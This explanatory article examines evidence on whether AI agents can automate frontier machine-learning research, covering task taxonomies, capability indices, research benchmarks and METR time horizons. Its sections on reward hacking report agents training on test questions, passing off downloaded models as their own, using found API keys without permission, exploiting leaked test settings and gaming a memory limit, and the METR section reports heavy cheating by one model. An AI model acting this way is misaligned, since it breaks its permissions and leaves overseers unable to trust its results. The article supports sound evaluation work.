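# Can AI automate frontier machine-learning research? How to judge the evidence

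## What it would mean to automate machine-learning research

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Its best-known products are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and can converse, write and program. Machine-learning researchers look for better ways to build such systems. Frontier research, which goes into the most capable models of the day, happens mostly inside a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

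Much of this research consists of writing and running programs, which language models can now do too. An agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. Researchers at the frontier companies use agents to write code, start experiments and find out why an experiment broke. When AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more with the next generation, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Researchers disagree about how far that process will go and how fast. Some of the disagreement arises because "automating research" can mean an agent that saves a programmer an afternoon or a company that no longer needs researchers.

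### One project in six phases

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has tried to list the tasks that make up the work. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) groups more than sixty tasks at a frontier company under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by their tasks. O\*NET's own entry for computer research scientists is too vague to show whether an AI system can do the job. One of the tasks in it, for example, is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions involving hardware and software. OpenAI has since adopted the six headings, as phases of research, to classify what its researchers' agents work on.

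Suppose a team wants to test a new optimiser, the rule that training uses to turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that hold what the model has learned. A better optimiser brings the model to the same quality with less computation. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

The team has to decide whether the optimiser deserves a researcher's time and a share of the chips ahead of other ideas, and later whether to continue. People have handed this phase to AI agents less than any other. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of agents' output.

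Next, the researcher designs an experiment to test her hypothesis that the new optimiser needs 20% less computation than the old one. She plans 40 training runs on models a hundredth of the size of the company's next large model, using each optimiser at five settings of the learning rate (how big a change the optimiser makes at each step) with four random starting points per setting. She tests several settings because a new optimiser easily beats a badly tuned old one.

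To build the experiment, the researcher or an agent writes the optimiser to work across many chips at once, prepares the data and checks both for bugs. To run it, someone starts the 40 runs, watches for problems and restarts any that fail because of a faulty machine. Epoch AI's "run" heading also includes maintaining large clusters and the service for paying users.

Then she analyses the results. Suppose the small models show the hoped-for saving of 20%, but four further runs, on models a tenth of full size, show only 12%. If the saving shrinks by eight percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, the large model will save only 4%, which may not be worth the risk of changing a method that works. But two runs per optimiser are weak evidence, and the drop could be noise. She must decide whether another round of larger tests is worth the cost. That takes research judgement, the ability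 to choose questions and experiments worth pursuing and to recognise when a line of work has failed. Researchers also call it taste.

Finally, she reports her findings to the people who plan the large run, who then have another decision to make. OpenAI describes the process as moving forward only when all the steps go right together, so a failure at any step can hold up the rest. A bottleneck is a part of the work that does not speed up and so limits the speed of the whole.

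The phases of research take unequal amounts of time. AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed for an earlier project said that hypotheses are quick to form and implementation is slow, but that both are crucial. An agent that only writes code could therefore save most of a researcher's hours and still leave her to form the hypotheses, on which the value of the project depends. A list of human tasks is also an incomplete guide, as Epoch AI concedes, because future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present research and might not need some of the tasks, such as writing a memo for colleagues.

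### Assistance and automation

AI assists research when it does parts of the work under a person's direction, and automates research when it does the work from start to finish. Suppose the optimiser test takes the researcher ten working days by hand. With an agent assisting her by writing code that she directs and reviews, she finishes in four. If the work is automated, she instead writes a paragraph of instructions, and after six days the agent returns a report that she can rely on. This saves fewer days than before, but the project takes perhaps an hour of her time, and she could have started twenty others the same morning. If she needed three days to check the report, the agent would only be assisting her.

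Most real cases lie somewhere between. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Helps now and then, for instance with a lookup or the polish of a text |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
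| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI's staff assigned the ratings by their own judgement and call the method quite subjective. The scale is still useful for interpreting other people's claims, because a company that reports agents "doing research" may mean a rating of 3 when the reader imagines a 5.

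### Compute and better methods

The researcher with twenty projects under way would soon run out of chips. Machine-learning researchers call computation, and the hardware that supplies it, "compute". A company uses training compute to train a model and experiment compute to try out ideas before and around the main training run.

Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. A model with a hundredth of the parameters, trained on a hundredth of the text, needs about one ten-thousandth of the compute. The 40 small runs in the example therefore use 0.4% of the large run's compute in total, while the four runs at a tenth of full size use 1% each, or 4% together. The small runs can give misleading results, and the more informative larger runs take nearly all of the compute used for testing. Testing about 23 ideas this way would use as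 much compute as the large run.

If the optimiser succeeds, the result is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. A true saving of 20% at full size means that 80 units of compute do what 100 did before, or 100 units do the work of 125. A company can also get a better model by buying more chips without changing its methods. New models usually combine both, so it is hard to tell from a better model alone how much the research contributed. Agents that do research add directly to algorithmic progress but do not add chips, and OpenAI expects that compute may become a bigger limit once other bottlenecks shrink.

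### Uplift and acceleration

Uplift is the amount of work a person or team gets done with AI divided by the amount they would get done without it. Acceleration is the rate at which AI capabilities improve divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. If a team that would finish four projects a quarter without AI finishes ten of similar size with it, its uplift is 2.5. If a company's models used to gain 12 points a year on a capability scale and now gain 18, the acceleration is 1.5.

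Uplift compares the current pace of research with what it would be without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Acceleration compares the current pace with the past pace, when much else was also different. A company that doubles its chips may therefore see acceleration without any uplift. There may also be no acceleration despite high uplift, if good ideas have become harder to find at the same rate.

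Even where AI causes the acceleration, uplift is normally the larger number, because people are only one input to research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR giving his own opinion, estimated from the growth in Anthropic's code output that coding agents might have raised what a researcher there gets done by a factor of 2.83. With compute counted as the other input, that would speed up research and development as a whole by a factor of only 1.77. Later in the year, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the acceleration there at 1.9, while staff with access to the best internal model rated their own uplift at around 12, about six times as high, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

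### How a capability index works

Any claim of acceleration requires a scale on which models from different years have comparable scores. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems with a score, cannot provide this scale, because new models soon solve nearly all of its problems and their scores no longer distinguish them, while weak models fail nearly all of the harder benchmark that replaces it.

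The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks, by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. It borrows its method from educational testing, where students who sat different exams also need comparable marks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

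expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, share a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

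A statistical procedure estimates C, D and a together by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. It uses no information about release dates or training compute. Models tested on several of the same benchmarks link the easy tests to the hard ones, so the procedure can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no test in common. To be included in the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. The procedure also gives a range of uncertainty for each model.

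Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Acceleration is safer to measure because it is a ratio of two growth rates, and changing the scale changes both rates by the same factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting rapid accelerations as one of the index's uses. However, the scale doesn't show whether gaining a point at 160 takes as much research as gaining one at 130, and the index's benchmarks leave out much of the "decide" phase.

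Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI, which it first published with its model Claude Mythos Preview. AECI uses the same method with different data. According to an online reference note titled *Epoch AI*, the data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and ECI values are not directly comparable. AECI is also harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI publishes the code for its index, but Anthropic showed its scores only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off that plot.

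### Good's argument

The idea that machines doing research could lead to runaway progress is older than the machine-learning industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

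One of the argument's two claims is that machines can do the research. Good derives this from his definition, since a machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual also surpasses them at designing machines. The definition doesn't establish when such a machine will exist or whether a less capable one could do the same job.

The other claim is that the gains compound. Whether they do depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which is an empirical question that no definition of automation can answer. Suppose that machines do all the research, that the latest generation took twelve months, and that each generation doubles the speed of research. If every new generation takes the same amount of work as the last, the next three arrive after six months, three months and six weeks, which is Good's explosion. If each takes twice the work of the one before, every generation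 still needs twelve months. If each takes three times the work, the intervals grow to 18 months and then 27.

The loop could also start before any machine surpasses everyone. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, because AI would probably make researchers substantially more productive first. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

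### Two milestones

Companies have begun to set targets on the way to automating research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two in October 2025: an intern-level research assistant for September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher for March 2028. OpenAI uses "automated research intern" to mean a system that completes well-defined pieces of research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September 2026, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal.

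The optimiser test would count as such a task once somebody had chosen it and written down the comparison to make. On Epoch AI's scale, that puts the intern at about 3 or 4 for building, running and some of the analysis, while people still make the decisions. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so it could cover both a system that completes such tasks half the time and one that nearly always does, although users would have to do far more checking with the first.

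OpenAI describes the "automated AI researcher" as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning (the kind of machine learning behind language models) and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Its work is meant to enable "iterative improvements". The system is no longer limited to well-defined tasks or to a few days, and people supervise it instead of directing it. But OpenAI doesn't specify how much progress would count or how much a supervisor may still decide, so observers could disagree in March 2028 about whether it has met the target.

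### Four questions in order

Much confusion about automated research comes from treating evidence on one question as an answer to another. The questions are best taken in this order, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

1. Can agents do the tasks? One can give an agent the optimiser test, or something like it, and see how often it returns a correct result and how long a task it can manage.
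2. Do people work faster? An agent that passes the test may still cost its user days of instruction and checking, so one has to compare people's work with AI and without it.
3. Does research as a whole go faster? Ten optimiser tests a quarter instead of four gain little if the company has chips for five, or if nobody has time to choose among the results. Here the evidence is the growth of capability itself, and how much of it AI caused.
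4. Does the gain feed itself? Faster research has to produce improvements large enough to speed up the next round by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down.

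## Testing agents on research tasks that can be scored

To test whether agents can do research, a tester needs tasks whose results a program can measure. A typical task gives the agent working code and limited time and computation to improve it. The tester then scores the result, usually on data that the agent couldn't see. Skilled people attempt the same task to provide a human baseline, since a score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what an expert would get.

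METR built RE-Bench (2024) on this pattern. In one of its tasks, the agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model, meaning it trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The agent has to make the script run faster without changing the resulting model. As a hypothetical example, suppose the script takes 100 minutes. Within an hour, an agent fixes some common inefficiencies and cuts the time to 60 minutes, while a human expert is still reading the code and hasn't made it any faster. By the evening, she has worked out that the chips spend much of their time waiting for one another, and her script takes 35 minutes. The agent is still trying variations on its first fixes and has reached 55 minutes.

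In METR's comparison, agents similarly led when both sides had a short time budget, but people gained more from extra hours. A short budget favours a system that writes code quickly and has seen many similar programs, so a claim that agents "beat experts" at a research task is incomplete unless it includes the time allowed.

### What replaced the early tests

Two other early tests used existing material. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) used contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. In PaperBench (2025), agents had to replicate published papers. Both tests and RE-Bench are now mainly of historical interest. METR added RE-Bench to the larger set of tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, and the other two have newer versions.

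OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of the model it released in September, describes MLE-Bench Revised, the successor to MLE-bench. OpenAI kept the most informative of the old problems and replaced the rest with ones from 2025 and 2026, for a total of 72. It ranks each solution against strong reference solutions, which it generates by using extra computation on the same problems. Readers therefore can't infer from a high rank how the agent would have placed among human competitors.

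*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends research replication to other disciplines. In a narrower test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, agents must rebuild biological AI models from published papers. According to OpenAI's card, a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual training to refuse risky requests reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks.

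MLE-Bench Revised is one of five tests with which OpenAI now measures whether a model could speed up AI research:

| Test | The agent's task | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel, a small program for one calculation, for OpenAI's own chips | Correct output in less time |
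| NanoGPT | Improve the program that trains a small language model | Training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Train an existing model further to do well on one benchmark | Progress towards an official model's score |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build models for machine-learning contests | Rank among reference solutions |

The debugging test is the closest to researchers' daily work because it uses real bugs, each of which took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. That was below the level at which OpenAI would consider a "High" rating for self-improvement. OpenAI has since given that rating to GPT-6.2 Astra. In most of these tasks, however, the agent knows that there is a bug to find. A researcher who gets a slightly disappointing result has to suspect a bug first, and may instead conclude that the idea was bad. OpenAI partly covers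 this with six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misbehaviour by other models, or faults in their training environments, without being told what to look for.

### Making a small model train faster

Anthropic and OpenAI both measure how much agents can speed up the training of a small language model. In Anthropic's test, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed.

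The speed-up grew about 17-fold over those eleven months, but that doesn't mean agents became 17 times as good at research, because a speed-up depends on how much waste the starting program contains. An agent might make a carelessly written program run 52 times as fast, but speed up one that experts had spent months tuning by only 1.1 times. A company's main training program is likely to be closer to the second. The human baseline also covers only speed-ups of up to 4 times. Going from 4 to 8 times could take a person another day or several weeks, so a speed-up of 52 times can't be converted into hours of human work.

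OpenAI's NanoGPT test uses a different scale. The agent gets one H100, a chip made by Nvidia, and has to reach a set level of prediction accuracy in as little training time as possible. Its score is

score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time,

with 0 as the minimum. The best human solution scores 72.38%. The next version of the model is reported to have come some way towards this. therandomarchivist, in *2027*, a personal blog post, gives an average saving of 42.87% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 14.59% for its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol. These figures need confirming against OpenAI's own card. Another blogger, thezvi, reviewed that card and called the NanoGPT result a huge jump, but gave no number.

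If the figures are right, Astra's training program runs 1.75 times as fast as the baseline, Sol's 1.17 times, and the best human program 3.62 times. Astra would then be well behind the best human result on OpenAI's test, although models had far exceeded the human benchmark on Anthropic's test months earlier. The results are compatible because Anthropic's test compares models with what one skilled person does in a working day or less, while OpenAI's compares them with the best solution any person has produced.

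The choice of scale also affects how large progress looks. Anthropic's rise from 3 to 52 times would be a rise from 67% to 98% on OpenAI's scale. Each halving of the training time doubles the score on Anthropic's scale, but on OpenAI's it adds only half as many points as the halving before, so large late improvements look small.

### Turning a base model into an assistant

Engineers call a language model a base model after its first and largest round of training. It can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. This involves choosing examples, picking a training method, and running and checking several attempts.

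*PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 to improve a small base model's score on a benchmark they knew in advance. When the paper appeared in March, the best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official assistants trained by the leading providers. Agents beat the official assistants in some narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, brought one model to 89% on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly.

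Newer agents have come closer. In *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, from 4.52% to 36.48%. This closed 79% of the gap to the official assistant version, which scored 44.81%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.77%. Sol's results varied widely between tests. Its model beat the official one at calling functions, by 93.5% to 84%, but scored 13.57% against 49.2% on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers.

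*RSI-Master* (2026) raised scores by adding a system around the agent to organise its experiments. It reached 54.49% with the same small model, about 11 points more than the coding agents Codex and Claude Code did alone. *RSI-Prime* (2026) instead trained the agent's own language model on post-training work, and the agent brought Qwen3-4B to 45.61%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many post-training tasks for training agents. Once developers train agents for this kind of task, scores on it may rise faster than the agents' ability to do other kinds of research.

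These percentages can't be read as a trend, because the untrained Qwen3-4B scores 4.52% in *TrainExplorer*, 15.49% in *RSI-Prime* and 28.06% in *RSI-Master*. The scores differ partly because *RSI-Prime* uses a later version of the benchmark, with different tasks and weights. But the untrained model's score varies even on HumanEval, a single test of writing code, where it gets 6.10%, 36.59% and 41.46% respectively. Comparisons between agents within one paper are safer.

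### Ten agents and six days

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a much larger post-training job. Ten models from different companies, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each worked as an agent on the same 30-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia. Each had up to six days, $300 for its own model calls and 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). No person chose the training data or wrote the training code. The agents knew that their models would be judged by people and scored on tests, but not which tests.

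Nvidia had already made its own assistant from this base model, and the researchers used it as the reference. They measured how much of the gap between the two an agent's model had closed:

progress = 100 × (agent's model − base model) / (Nvidia's assistant − base model).

If the base model scores 20 on a benchmark and Nvidia's assistant scores 70, a model that scores 58 has closed 76% of the gap. The model that GPT-6 Astra trained closed a median of 76% of the gap across twelve benchmarks. The other nine agents' models closed between 32% and 57%.

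People also compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, Astra's model and Nvidia's were level, at 1,095 and 1,094. Without the adjustment, Nvidia's led 1,182 to 1,161. The agents then had three more days to improve their models, using the votes from the first round. In a short set of 65 direct contests afterwards, Nvidia's assistant beat Astra's improved model 39 times and lost 18.

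The result is impressive as engineering. All ten agents produced a working assistant, and much of their work went into getting the training to run at all. GLM-5.3, for instance, spent seven hours running 39 test jobs with a standard training program, then replaced it with its own, which ran about seven times as fast.

The work was more conventional as research. Every agent began by fine-tuning on public collections of instructions and answers, and six went on to train on pairs of better and worse answers, both established methods. The reference, Nvidia's assistant, was also weaker than it could have been, because the researchers switched off its mode for reasoning at length before answering, to match how most of the agents' models worked. One of the agents' models did reason at length, and it scored 66.7% on a mathematics competition where Nvidia's scored 21.7%. Human engineers did not attempt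 the job with the same six days and chips, so the 24% gap to Nvidia's product doesn't measure the gap between the agents and human researchers.

Agents that used more GPU-hours didn't make more progress on the benchmark; the correlation across the ten agents was −0.01. Astra submitted its final model after 43 hours and kept training in the remaining days but never beat it, while six others submitted their final models in the last 14 hours. The agents of 2026 can work for days, but it isn't clear that they have overcome the weakness RE-Bench found in 2024, when agents gained less than people from extra time.

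### How scores rise without better research

An agent that games the scoring instead of doing the task is reward hacking. The agents in *PostTrainBench* sometimes trained their models on the test questions, or downloaded a finished assistant and submitted it as their own. Some found API keys, which are passwords for paid AI services, and used them without permission to generate training data. When writing kernels, an agent can run the calculation on the computer's ordinary processor instead of the chip under test, or interfere with the timing.

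The score alone often doesn't reveal such cheating, because a model trained on the test questions simply scores well. Testers have to read the record of what the agent did. In PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI has a language model check each attempt, and any attempt it classes as cheating gets a zero. This method depends on the checker's accuracy. A leak can be as small as the name of a setting. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model worked out that exactly one would, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI found this by reading transcripts and has since retired the test.

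Huang and colleagues reduced the temptation by not naming the benchmarks, but they still saw an agent follow a rule in a way that hardly served its purpose. Some agents had reserved so much memory that chips stood idle, so the organisers limited memory to 64 gigabytes per chip. One minute later, Grok 4.7 changed its evaluation jobs from one chip with 80 gigabytes to two chips with 120 gigabytes in total, which met the limit but used more chips and more memory.

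Test answers can also get into training data by accident, because public datasets often contain copies of benchmark questions. An agent that doesn't check for them would score higher than a more careful one. GPT-6 Astra found such questions in its data on each of the first two days of RSI Arena, and both times it removed them and started again from the base model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro deleted more than 200,000 rows of data for the same reason.

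The agent may also have seen the solution during training. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it was given, then recalled a different, published flaw and used that one. The same could happen with any well-known research task that has public solutions. New or private tasks are the best protection, which is a reason to give more weight to results on OpenAI's internal bugs than to results on old Kaggle contests.

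Some of the apparent gain from post-training comes from learning the answer format. In *TrainExplorer*, the untrained Qwen3-4B scores 4.91% on GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to state an answer that the scoring program could read. Teaching it to do so raises the score without teaching it any science. Format errors can also make a result look too low, as when one model in RSI Arena scored 2.3% on a version of the same test because it left out the required last line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers.

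Human judges have weaknesses too, and one is that they tend to prefer longer answers. In RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's model had the lowest rating after the first round, when its median answer was 61 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). After three days of work with the votes, its median answer was 508 tokens and it had closed most of the rating gap with Nvidia's assistant. Some of that gain is a real improvement, since people want complete answers. But across the ten models, changes in human ratings were unrelated to changes in benchmark scores.

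Qualities that nobody scores can get worse. The instructions in RSI Arena didn't mention safety, and three of the ten models gave more useful help with harmful requests than the base model did. On this measure, where lower is safer, MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model rose from 2.6 to 24.5 during the second round.

All of these tests use models far smaller than those at the frontier. OpenAI says that success on NanoGPT doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and operate training runs at frontier scale. A saving on a small model may shrink on a large one, as in the example of the new optimiser. An agent working on a small model can also try things until one works, which no company could do with its largest run. The ten agents in RSI Arena started 5,391 jobs between them, of which 6% failed and 8% were cancelled, at little cost.

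Finally, a test becomes less useful for measuring progress as agents approach its maximum score. OpenAI dropped an older coding test because models were close to the maximum, and it considers even MLE-Bench Revised closer to saturation than the original. PostTrainBench Lite caps its score by design. An agent gets the full score for matching the official assistant and nothing more for beating it, so the score won't show any improvement beyond that level.

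### Which phases of research the tests reach

These tests best cover two of Epoch AI's six phases of research, building and running. Agents write training code, prepare data, start jobs and recover from failures, and doing any of this badly lowers their score. The same skills already matter inside companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a brief prompt to find suitable settings, select chips and run Luna's post-training script. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later qualified the claim. Choosing settings for a script and running it is useful, but it is a much smaller achievement than inventing a training method.

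The tests partly cover analysis, such as finding the cause of a bug or noticing that the training data contain test questions. But an agent can handle the rest of a task well and still analyse its own results badly. In RSI Arena, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote a 60-question test, saw its model answer 59 correctly and stopped after 12 hours, with 981 of its 1,000 GPU-hours unused. Its model had closed 41% of the gap. A more careful researcher would have suspected that the test was too easy.

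The scores hardly depend on how well the agent communicates. A program measures the speed of the code or the accuracy of the model, and the agent doesn't have to explain its findings well enough for someone else to decide what to do next.

Design and decision are harder to judge, because the tester has already chosen the question, the measure of success and the budget. The agent still has to choose an approach and recognise when to abandon it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that agents stick to their first strategy. Giving them experience from earlier attempts, or more computation for reasoning, made them better at carrying out that strategy but didn't lead them to abandon it. They were able to carry out a different strategy, so they lacked the judgement to switch, not the ability.

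A final score can't reveal this weakness when the first strategy happens to suit the task. The paper therefore recommends that testers also report how often agents change strategy, and that they copy a run halfway through, switch the strategy in the copy and compare the results. It also found that human advice helped more at decision points during a run than in a review before training began.

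## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

A training speed-up and a rank among reference solutions have no common unit, so they can't be combined into one measure of progress. METR measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them, which works for almost any task. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's chart of rising horizons is now perhaps the best-known picture of AI progress.

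### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first needs tasks with known human times. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools the agents get. If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks instead, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

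The agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores every attempt. Suppose an agent tries eight tasks, two at each of four lengths, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 11 |
| 1 hour | 8 |
| 4 hours | 4 |
| 16 hours | 1 |

METR fits a logistic curve to such results, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses for its capability index:

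chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here, t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from 15 to 30 minutes counts as much as going from 8 to 16 hours. The best fit to the invented results is h = 2 hours and b = 0.77. The agent's 80% horizon is about 35 minutes, where the curve crosses 80%. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the fit on random resamples of its data.

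A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), lists confusing the two among the common misreadings. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

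The parts of a long task also have to depend on each other. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Starting 40 training runs in the optimiser test is likewise a short task repeated. Working out why the saving shrinks on larger models is closer to a long task, because each result changes what to try next.

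### Seven months, four months or 89 days

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from following noisy data too closely. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. The first four values below are therefore somewhat too high, mainly for the newer models.

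| Model | Date | 50% horizon | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) | After |

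The original paper put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019. The January estimates gave doubling times of 196 days over the full series, 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards. In a year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 40 hours at the seven-month rate and to about 200 hours at the 89-day rate.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 of December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures imply a doubling every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1, every 3.4 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, and every 4.7 months over the whole span. The March correction matters much less, because lowering the latest values by a fifth removes only a third of a doubling, which would lengthen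 a doubling time of 89 days to roughly 93.

Later estimates of the doubling time cluster around four months, close to the 131 days METR found when measuring from 2023. Whether growth sped up after 2024 is less clear. As Lee points out, the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

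A single result can change the estimate a lot when the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest task tested. Suppose a better agent succeeds in all 12 attempts at 15-minute tasks, all 12 at one-hour tasks, 11 of 12 at four-hour tasks and 9 of 12 at sixteen-hour tasks. The fitted curve crosses 50% at about 36 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task. With one more success at sixteen hours, the crossing moves to about 66 hours.

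Sparse data was also a problem at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes because its failure on every two-to-four-hour task pulled the curve down.

Cheating makes estimates of a model's horizon even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules or exploits a loophole as a failure, which put Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes put it above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to the trade outlet R&D World.

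None of the three treatments is satisfactory. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the agent's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out threw away data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

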